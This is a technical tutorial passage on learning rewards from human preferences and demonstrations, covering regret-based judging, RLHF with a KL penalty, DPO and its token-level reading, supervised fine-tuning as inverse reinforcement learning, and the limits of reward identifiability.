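Bootstrapped return has an advantage when the judge is wrong about the world. Suppose a judge prefers clips in which the driver heads for a tunnel, because the judge believes it leads straight to work, but the tunnel is closed. An observer who assumes regret and knows about the closure will conclude that the judge likes being near tunnels. An observer who assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to a mistaken estimate of future reward. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this approach recovers a reward that represents the judge's goals, provided that the judge ranks segments by the futures they imagine will follow. It also works if people compare summed rewards. However, the observer has to learn the judge's estimates as well as the reward.

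A judge might also predict what the particular driver on the screen will do next. Suppose a left turn leads to a road with an exit for work. A driver who takes the exit gets a remaining reward of −1, but this driver always misses it and gets −5. After a right turn, the remaining reward is always −3. A judge who assumes perfect driving from then on will prefer the left turn 88% of the time, while one who expects the driver to miss the exit will prefer the left turn 12% of the time.

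Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) model the second kind of judge in *SP3O*, arguing that people can extrapolate from behaviour they have just watched without knowing the optimal policy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the reasoning steps of language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They compare the best value available before a step with the value of taking that step and letting the current model continue. Both methods outperformed earlier ones in most of their tests, but a better policy is only indirect evidence of how people judge.

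### Can instructions change how people judge?

We could also try to get people to follow a chosen preference model, instead of looking for the one that fits them best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They displayed the score for each segment, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements by summed reward, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements by regret.

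The table shows how often people chose the segment with the better score. In each cell, the first figure is for a control group and the second is for a group encouraged to use that score.

| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
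| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People's answers are easy to influence, especially towards summed reward. There was less room to move them towards regret, because the control groups already followed it more closely in all four experiments. People trained to use regret also agreed with it more, at 6.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 for summed reward. But in the experiment with a second game, they found regret harder to work out, which may be why that training did not carry over.

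Preferences that agree more closely with a model do not always produce a better reward. When people learned to judge by summed reward, the rewards fitted to their answers led to worse policies than the rewards fitted to the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using answers based on summed reward to distinguish between certain rewards.

These control groups provide the most recent human evidence, and they favour regret over summed reward. But the evidence is narrow, because it comes from simple games whose rewards the researchers had taught the participants, and most groups had only nine or ten people. In the experiment on wording, the comprehension checks removed 33 of the 60 participants.

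The four experiments also used deterministic games, where regret equals the loss in the best achievable return from the start of a segment to its end. They show that people consider more than the rewards collected, but they don't show whether people judge the decision itself or the situation it leads to. A fifth experiment separated the two by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. With ten people per group, neither of the new questions moved answers significantly towards its intended score. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" moved answers towards regret, although it was meant to draw attention to results.

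Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people both kinds of question. For the mountain road, answers about results would show that a clear trip is better than the valley trip by 2 and a foggy one is worse by 4. Answers about decisions would show that choosing the mountain road is worse than choosing the valley by 1. Together, the answers imply that the person thinks a clear pass and fog are equally likely, since 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Neither set of answers would be enough on its own to infer that belief.

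## How does the link enter the training of language models?

Two answers to the same prompt usually start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, so it makes no difference whether people judge them by summed reward or by regret.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state can only be "The color of the sky is". An answer ends when the model picks an end token or the text reaches a length limit. The reward is the only part of this process that we don't know.

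Appending a token involves no chance, so the trajectory model applies without any correction for randomness, and each trajectory is a whole answer. Text also can't loop back to an earlier state, so Z is finite if there is a length limit. Calculating Z is still infeasible. In a road network, a backward pass can share work among the many routes that pass through the same junction, but two different texts never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of a hundred tokens, and a backward pass would have to visit them all.

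### Reward with a penalty for change

In the classic form of RLHF, developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, then train the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ D(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and stops the model from always giving a single high-scoring answer.

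To find the best policy, define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = λ log(π\*/π_ref) + λ log Z(x). If we substitute this for r, the objective becomes

λ log Z(x) − λ D(π ‖ π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

This is the relative-entropy form of the trajectory model, with π_ref as the base distribution. The developer chooses the multiplier λ instead of fitting it to demonstrations, as the observer does with the weights in IRL.

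Suppose a model can summarise a post in only three ways, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Summary A (reward 0) | Summary B (reward 1) | Summary C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

### Direct preference optimisation

With real text, nobody can compute π\* from this formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning to approximate it, repeatedly generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoided reinforcement learning by solving the formula for the reward. The derivation has three steps.

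1. Write the reward in terms of its own optimal policy: r(x, y) = λ log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).
2. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Both answers have the same prompt, so λ log Z(x) cancels.
3. Replace π\* with the model π that we are training, and maximise the likelihood of people's answers.

The probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is now

σ(λ log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

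This method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), and λ log(π/π_ref) is its *implicit reward*. For the optimal policy at λ = 1 in the table, the implicit rewards of the three summaries are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the true rewards minus log Z, so they differ from each other by the same amounts as the true rewards. Contrastive preference learning, which came later in 2023, has the same structure as DPO but no reference policy.

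For each comparison, training follows the gradient

λ × (probability the model gave to the opposite answer) × (∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)).

Suppose we start from the reference policy with λ = 1, and a person prefers B to A. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the model gave the opposite answer a probability of 0.5. If we can adjust each summary's score freely, a step of size 1 raises B's score by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5. A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.30, B's rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and C's stays at 0.20. The model now predicts that people will prefer B to A 73% of the time, so a second answer would have a weight of 0.27 if it favoured B and 0.73 if it favoured A. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

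A real language model uses the same parameters for every answer instead of keeping a separate score for each, so an update also changes the probabilities of texts that nobody has compared.

The original DPO experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to a human-written one 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method. In a direct comparison, human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO became popular because it matched a much more complicated procedure in these experiments, but the results don't settle which method works better with today's models.

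### Two separate exponentials

The derivation of DPO uses the exponential function twice, for unrelated reasons. It appears in the Bradley-Terry model, which describes how often a person picks the worse of two answers, given how much worse it is. It also appears in the formula for π\*, which describes how a language model should behave if developers penalize it, with weight λ, for moving away from the reference model.

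Suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time, so the fitted difference in reward is 1. The reference policy gives B odds of 0.6 to 1 over A. At λ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies these odds by e, giving 1.6 to 1. At λ = 0.2, it multiplies them by e⁵, giving 89 to 1. The judge is equally noisy in both cases, so the preference data don't determine which λ to use.

The judge's noise affects the result. If the same person, with the same values, took more care and preferred B 88% of the time, the fitted difference would be 2 and the odds at λ = 1 would rise to 4.4 to 1. Halving λ with the original judge would have had the same effect. If every recorded answer favours B, the best fit gives A a probability of zero however large λ is, just as a route that wins every comparison has infinite strength.

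We could also change either exponential independently. If the noise in people's judgments were normally distributed, we would replace σ with the normal cumulative distribution function, and log Z(x) would still cancel because the probability of a preference would still depend only on the difference in rewards. If developers replaced the KL divergence with another penalty, the optimal policy would change, but people would still judge answers the same way.

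### Logits as soft Q-values

DPO treats a whole answer as a single choice, although the model produces it token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same method by treating each token as a choice. A language model computes a score called a *logit* for each possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A softmax also turns soft Q-values into action probabilities, so we can read the logits as soft Q-values.

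With a reference policy, the soft Bellman equations become

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Since λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), it follows that

λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When we add this up over an answer, the soft values in the middle cancel, leaving the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt. Both answers have the same prompt, so its soft value cancels when we compare them, and this gives us DPO again.

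The equation also gives each token a score, even if the only reward comes at the end. For example, a model might answer a maths question by choosing a method and then doing the calculation. The reference policy chooses the right method half the time, and then calculates correctly half the time. The wrong method never gives a correct answer. The reward is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and λ = 1. In the optimal policy, choosing the right method scores +0.48 and choosing the wrong one scores −0.95. After the right method, a correct calculation scores +0.57 and a slip scores −1.43. An answer with a slip therefore has the same total as an answer with the wrong method, −0.95, but its negative score is on the calculation, where the mistake was made.

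Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this effect in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The trained model gave low scores to the false details and left the other tokens' scores almost unchanged. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

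The token-level equations imply that, for a fixed prompt, the most probable answer under the optimal policy is the one with the highest total of reward plus λ log π_ref. *Beam search*, which keeps several promising partial answers instead of one, should therefore find answers with a higher reward. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

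They also explain why DPO often makes the preferred answers less probable. Averaged over the reference policy's answers, log(π/π_ref) equals −D(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the example, it is −0.10 after the single update. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, and those answers must then lose probability on average. The rejected answers lose more, and other texts gain.

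On the token-level reading, as with contrastive preference learning, any model is optimal for *some* reward, but that reward need not be one anyone would want. The cancellation also depends on deterministic transitions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest using DPO to train agents that browse the web, but if the same action can return different results, luck affects the comparison between trajectories, and an agent may learn to prefer actions that merely happened to turn out well.

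### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a model on examples of good answers before they collect any comparisons. This stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, maximises the log-probability of each token in the examples. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that this stage, which researchers usually think of as imitation with no reward involved, is also a form of IRL. Specifically, it is a form of inverse soft-Q learning, a 2021 method that fits soft Q-values to demonstrations.

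1. The method maximises the demonstrations' total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, Σ r(s, a) − V(s₀). In the trajectory model, this is the log-likelihood of a demonstration.
2. Since r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), we can replace each reward with a difference between soft values.
3. Regrouping the soft values gives Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)], because the soft value at the end is zero.
4. Each term is log π(a|s), so the sum is the objective of supervised fine-tuning.

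The proof needs deterministic transitions, no discounting and no extra penalty on the size of the reward.

An equivalence of this kind does not improve the model by itself. For a fine-tuned model π̂, the recovered reward of a whole answer is log π̂(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Suppose we now train a new model π to maximise that reward plus entropy, as the causal model prescribes. The objective is

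E[log π̂(y|x)] + H(π) = −D(π ‖ π̂),

and its maximum is at π = π̂. We get back the model we started with. Any improvement has to come from changing something, whether that is the fitting method, the reward or the weight on entropy.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the fitting method. They showed that inverse soft-Q learning with a penalty on the reward minimises the average over tokens of

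−log π(a|s) + c × [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]².

The expression in square brackets is the reward implied by the model's logits, so c sets the strength of the penalty on large implied rewards. At c = 0 this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When c is positive, a token's probability has to be consistent with the values of the text before and after it, which lets later tokens influence earlier ones.

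The researchers tested this on summarisation, translation and school-level maths problems, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. Accuracy rose a little, and the models' answers became more varied. Each training update took 4% longer for the smallest T5 model and 31% longer for the largest. When training data were scarce, the penalty prevented the overfitting that affected ordinary fine-tuning.

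The recovered rewards improved more clearly. For summaries, their rank correlation with a standard measure of how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for rewards taken from ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, the figures were 0.43 and −0.05. For the maths problems they were only 0.17 and −0.02, perhaps because the score depends on the final number alone. These correlations came from a version of the method that also trained on some of the model's own answers. Good answers alone provide little information about how to score bad ones, and Wulfmeier and colleagues found the added answers important for consistent results.

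Li, Vu and colleagues changed the reward instead. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model that maximises their sum is drawn towards short answers. They therefore subtracted the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s).

A token gets a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. After training on 100,000 examples, the model continued with reinforcement learning on this reward, using the same prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers to the fine-tuned model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A figure above 50% is an improvement.

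| Starting model | Reward for each token | Same reward, given only at the end | Each token, without the halfway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

The last column uses log π_final, the reward that the equivalence supports, and training on it made every model worse. The improvement depends on subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability, which the equivalence does not justify. The resulting reward has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with the halfway copy as the reference. Training on it pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. This seems useful, but it is closer to extrapolation than to discovering what the people who wrote the examples wanted.

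### Rewards from a model's own logits

If supervised fine-tuning is IRL, then so is pretraining, because it uses the same objective on large amounts of ordinary text. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded that every language model trained this way contains a general-purpose reward, which they called the *endogenous reward*. They computed it from the logits as Q(s, a) − V(s′), with no further training.

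The score for a single token is partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit in one state leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it adds 5 to the reward of the token chosen there and subtracts 5 from the reward of the token before it. Fine-tuning and IRL have the same solutions, but the logits are only one solution among many. *LC-ERD* (2026), a method for self-improving reasoning, builds on the claim that this equivalence makes the logits soft Q-values. When the token rewards are summed over a complete answer, the arbitrary amounts cancel, leaving the answer's log-probability plus an arbitrary amount that depends on the prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them. This may explain why rewards from ordinary fine-tuning did so badly in Wulfmeier and colleagues' correlations, which compared answers to different prompts.

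Within a prompt, the ranking does carry information. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that used the same model without training scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward's highest score was 91.2%, on safety, but its widest lead over the other reward models was on chat, where it scored 84.7% and the next best scored 71.2%. It scored 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, behind the best trained models, and only 49.4% on the hardest pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, so these scores do not show how much reward a purely pretrained model contains.

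One advantage is that a prompt can change the reward's standard. The reward matched academic preferences 77% of the time with instructions to judge as an academic, but only 30% of the time with instructions to judge as an entertainment expert.

Li, Xu and colleagues then used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train the same model, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their theoretical explanation, small errors accumulate, so the model's shortfall from the demonstrator can grow in proportion to H²ε, where H is the length of an answer and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token. After reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, the shortfall can grow only in proportion to Hε.

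These are worst-case bounds, and ε covers every possible text, including texts unlike anything in the training data, where errors may be very large. A simpler explanation is available. If the reward is log π̂ and the reference is also π̂, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π̂(y|x)^(1 + 1/λ).

Li, Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which gives an exponent of 101. An answer twice as probable as another becomes 2¹⁰¹ times as probable, so the ideal result of training is a model that almost always gives its most probable answer. The original model tended to drift into nonsense as its answers went on, and concentrating on probable answers would reduce that. This explanation fits their argument that a second round of training would gain nothing, since the most probable answer would stay the same.

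The reliability of such a reward depends on who wrote the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions of the proof. That assumption may be reasonable for carefully written answers, but it isn't for text from the internet. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had pointed out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but shouldn't state it as true half the time. A reward based on log-probability favours whatever people write most often, and Li, Xu and colleagues warn that training on it could amplify a model's existing biases.

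For reasoning, a more useful value is the chance that the current attempt will end in a correct answer. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that predict this chance. It motivates the search with the soft-Q equations, but presents them as an idealised case, not as proof that such neurons exist.

### Current practice

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the classic pipeline became one part of a longer process. InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard, used about 10,000 example answers, a reward model trained on comparisons, and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 made reinforcement learning on such tasks the main stage and used preference-based reward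 models near the end for general requests.

In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then combine them through *on-policy distillation*. In this method, a student model learns from the specialists' assessments of its own output. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each. Training methods still vary widely between laboratories.

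DPO is still far simpler to run than reinforcement learning, which needs much more infrastructure, but Lambert reports that reinforcement-learning methods "continue to win out". The reasons for their advantage are not well understood, though these methods seem to improve a model's weak points without damaging its other abilities.

For maths and code, this shift removes the inverse problem of inferring a reward from human behaviour, because a program checks the answer. The formula for the optimum still applies if developers keep the KL penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and λ = 0.5. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer are e² times higher, which raises the success rate to 65%. The correct answers keep their proportions relative to one another, so a rare but elegant solution stays just as rare relative to a common one. Requests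 without a checkable answer still need a reward that reflects what people prefer, and the Bradley-Terry model is still a standard way to train one.

Distillation also uses log-probabilities as a reward. A student that minimises D(student ‖ teacher) on its own answers maximises the teacher's log-probability plus its own entropy. As we saw, this training changes nothing when teacher and student are the same model, but otherwise the student learns to write what the teacher would write, including the teacher's mistakes.

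## How much of the reward can the data determine?

Training a language model to maximize its own log-probabilities plus entropy gives back the same model. Similarly, if we could watch a driver forever, we would know π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state, and a reward of log π(a|s) would explain the driver's behaviour perfectly. Infinitely many other rewards would explain it just as well, and some of them lead to very different predictions once the roads change.

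### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

In the causal model, log π(a|s) is the soft Q of the action minus the soft value of the state. The soft value is the same for every action, so demonstrations determine only differences between soft Q-values within a state:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s).

*Potential shaping* changes the reward but not these differences. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of the trip, and let

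r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Gleave and Toyer prove the same for softmax behaviour.

1. Try Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the soft Q for the new reward. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the log-sum-exp falls by that amount too, and the new soft value is V(s) − Φ(s).
2. Put this into the soft Bellman equation. The right-hand side is the expected value of r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)).
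3. The two Φ(s′) terms cancel, leaving Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which is what we tried. The equation has only one solution, so this is it.
4. The differences within each state are the same as before, and so are the action probabilities.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits a given policy. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its soft value:

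r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

Setting v to zero gives the reward log π(a|s). The exponentials of this reward are the action probabilities, which add up to 1 in every state, so the soft value is log 1 = 0 everywhere, as assumed. An agent with this reward never needs to look ahead, because every state has the same value.

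In the network with three equally good routes, the driver turns left two-thirds of the time, towards a fork where both roads lead to work. The table shows two rewards that fit this behaviour.

| Choice | True reward | log π |
|---|---|---|
| Left at home | 0 | −0.41 |
| Right at home | 0 | −1.10 |
| Either road at the fork | 0 | −0.69 |

Under the second reward, all three trips have a return of −1.10, so they are still equally good.

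### When the roads change

Suppose the city rebuilds the junction so that the right turn leads to the fork and the left turn leads straight to work. A driver with the true reward would now turn left one-third of the time, because only one of the three routes begins that way. A driver whose reward was log π would still turn left two-thirds of the time, even though the two rewards produced the same behavior before the change.

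The second reward fails because it credits the left turn with the value of the fork it used to lead to. If we had credited the arrival at the fork instead, the prediction would have been right. Potential shaping preserves behaviour under any transition probabilities, provided that Φ(s′) is evaluated at the state actually reached. But nobody had seen a right turn lead to the fork, so we could not determine from the data whether to credit the left turn or the arrival.

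Chance adds another ambiguity. The mountain road returns 3 in clear weather and −3 in fog, each half the time, while the valley road always returns 1. A driver who can't see the weather in advance responds only to the mountain road's average, which is 0. Returns of 20 and −20 would produce the same behaviour, and so would −3 in clear weather and 3 in fog. If the pass became clear on 80% of days, the three averages would be 1.8, 12 and −1.8, and the predicted behaviour would differ.

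| Mountain return in clear weather and in fog | Mountain road chosen before | Mountain road chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 27% | 69% |
| 0 and 0 | 27% | 27% |
| −3 and 3 | 27% | 6% |

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that these two ambiguities are the only ones for softmax demonstrators, apart from rewards in places the driver can't reach. They also proved that, because of the second ambiguity, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, we can choose any expected rewards for the new environment and find a reward that produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. For example, to give the mountain road an expected reward of 12 in the better weather, we would use returns of 20 and −20. This result requires that the reward can vary with the state an action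 leads to.

Any reward that fits will do for someone who only wants to reproduce the driver's behaviour on the same roads, but economists also want to predict how people would respond to new policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Forecasts like this depend on having recovered the right reward, which a good fit to past behaviour can't establish.

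### Ways to remove the ambiguity

Cao and colleagues' formula has one free number for each state, so one extra fact about each state can be enough. Suppose we know the reward of one action in every state, which we can call the *anchor*. Writing a₀ for the anchor action, the formula becomes

v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀|s).

We know everything on the right, so this is a set of n linear equations for the n unknown values of v. When γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution, and we can then calculate the rewards of all the other actions.

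In the three-route network, suppose we know that the right turn and one of the roads at the fork both have a reward of 0. The equation for the fork gives v = −log(1/2) = log 2, and the equation for home gives log 3. The reward for turning left is then log(2/3) + log 3 − log 2 = 0, which is correct.

A wrong anchor causes errors elsewhere. If both roads at the fork were worth −1 but we assumed one was worth 0, we would overestimate the fork's soft value by 1 and underestimate the left turn by 1. The total for each trip would still be right, so we would not notice the mistake until the junction changed.

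Observing the same person in a second environment can replace the anchor. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. The rebuilt junction is an example. Let D be the reward for turning left minus the reward for turning right, and let V be the soft value of the fork. The log-odds of turning left were D + V = log 2 before the change and D − V = −log 2 after it. Adding the two equations gives D = 0, so the driver's reward for turning left is the same as for turning right.

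Some changes don't help distinguish the two rewards in the earlier table. For example, if the city instead closes one of the two roads at the fork, both rewards predict that the driver will split evenly between left and right.

Small changes help in theory but not much in practice. Suppose the original junction stays, but on one day in twenty a diversion sends drivers who turn right to the fork, and drivers must choose before knowing whether the diversion is in place. The log-odds of turning left fall by only V/20, which lowers the probability from 66.7% to 65.9%. To recover V, we multiply the observed change in log-odds by 20, so an error of 0.05 in that change becomes an error of 1 in V. Cao and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that the equations must be well conditioned because we always estimate policies with some error.

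A task with a deadline can serve as a series of different environments. If the reward function does not change over time, and we know when the task ends and what the final state is worth, the last choice depends only on the immediate reward and that known final value. Earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Comparing choices made at different times can identify the reward up to a constant, if the person can reach a varied enough range of states in the time available.

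Restricting the form of the reward also helps, as in Fu and colleagues' method for rewards that depend only on the state. But the method requires the states to be linked in a particular way, and ordinary grids can fail this requirement. If a grid is coloured like a chessboard and the agent always moves to a neighbouring cell, every move takes it to a cell of the other colour. Adding c to the reward of every white cell and subtracting c/γ from every black one therefore never favours one move over another. Gleave and Toyer note that allowing the agent to stay where it is solves this problem, but they could not determine whether standard test environments meet the requirement.

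### What comparisons add

With unlimited softmax comparisons of complete trips, we would know the difference in return between every pair of trips from the same start. This would remove the ambiguity about chance. People would prefer the clear mountain trip to the valley trip 88% of the time and the foggy one 2% of the time, so the clear trip's return must be 2 higher than the valley trip's and the foggy trip's must be 4 lower. We could then predict correctly that the driver will take the mountain road 69% of the time in the better weather.

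Comparisons of complete trips still can't reveal potential shaping, because it changes the return of every trip from the same start by the same amount. In the three-route network, they therefore wouldn't tell us whether the driver likes turning left. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined, even when there is an unlimited amount of it. The table leaves out rewards in parts of the environment that the data can't reach, and it assumes that we know β.

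| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward varies with its outcome |
| Softmax comparisons of complete trips | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Softmax comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
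| Error-free comparisons of complete trips | At least the scale of reward and the same potential shaping |

Comparisons of clips determine the reward so well because the theory allows any comparison, including one between a single step and no step at all, which reveals the reward for that step. Real datasets rarely include such comparisons, and when clips are of equal length, the constant described earlier remains undetermined. The result also assumes that people judge clips by summed reward. If they judge by regret, as the delivery-van experiments suggest, even unlimited comparisons reveal only advantages, which leaves the same ambiguities as demonstrations do.

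Perfect answers are less informative about the reward than noisy ones. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks the clear mountain trip above the valley trip and the valley trip above the foggy mountain trip. Returns of 3, 1 and −3 fit this ranking, but so do 30, 1 and −3. If the weather is clear half the time, the valley road is best under the first set of returns and the mountain road is best under the second. If the judge is noisy, we can estimate the difference between two returns from how often they rank the trips wrongly.

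We can also ask an error-free judge about gambles. If the person is indifferent between the valley road and the mountain road when the chance of clear weather is two-thirds, the valley road's return must lie two-thirds of the way from the mountain road's return in fog to its return in clear weather. Skalse and colleagues show that enough questions like this determine differences in return up to a common scale. They also caution that inferring the sizes of these differences from a person's mistakes depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, so an observer with the wrong choice model will infer the wrong sizes.

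### Scale and rationality

No amount of softmax data can separate β from the scale of reward. We saw that only their product affects a single choice, and the same holds when people plan ahead. With rationality β, the soft Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))].

Multiplying both sides of the soft Bellman equation by β gives the equation for β = 1, with βr in place of r and βQ in place of Q. Since the action probabilities depend only on βQ, a person with reward r and rationality β behaves exactly like one with reward βr and rationality 1. This holds in every environment, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help distinguish β from the scale of r.

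Software that fixes β at 1 will still return a definite scale, but that scale combines how much people care with how consistently they choose. Suppose one commuter takes the main road over back streets 88% of the time at each stage, and another does so 73% of the time. The fitted difference in reward between the two options is 2 for the first commuter and 1 for the second. The first may care twice as much about avoiding back streets, or may simply choose more carefully. If a planner adds up the two fitted rewards, the first commuter's wishes count double in either case.

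### With a limited number of comparisons

Zhu and colleagues proved how quickly a fitted reward improves with data, assuming that it is linear in d known features and that people follow the Bradley-Terry model. Take the error in each fitted reward difference, and average the squares over the pairs that people compared. With probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of that average is at most

(C/g) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

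where n is the number of comparisons and C is a fixed constant. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The number g is p(1 − p) for the most one-sided comparison possible, where p is the probability of the more likely answer. It is about 0.2 if rewards never differ by more than 1 and about 0.0003 if they can differ by 8, because near-certain answers say little about how large a difference is.

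This bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options where this limit causes a problem. We can restate it as a choice of roads, in which a toll has a weight of −1 and a view has a weight of 0.1.

| Road | Reward |
|---|---|
| Toll, with a view | −0.9 |
| Toll, no view | −1 |
| Free, no view | 0 |
| Free, with a view | 0.1 |

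All but one of the n comparisons are between the two toll roads, so they give information only about views. Only the last, between the two roads without a view, gives information about tolls. The person will choose the toll road there with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If they do, maximum likelihood gives tolls a positive weight, and a policy that takes the best road under the fitted reward will take a toll road and lose at least 1.

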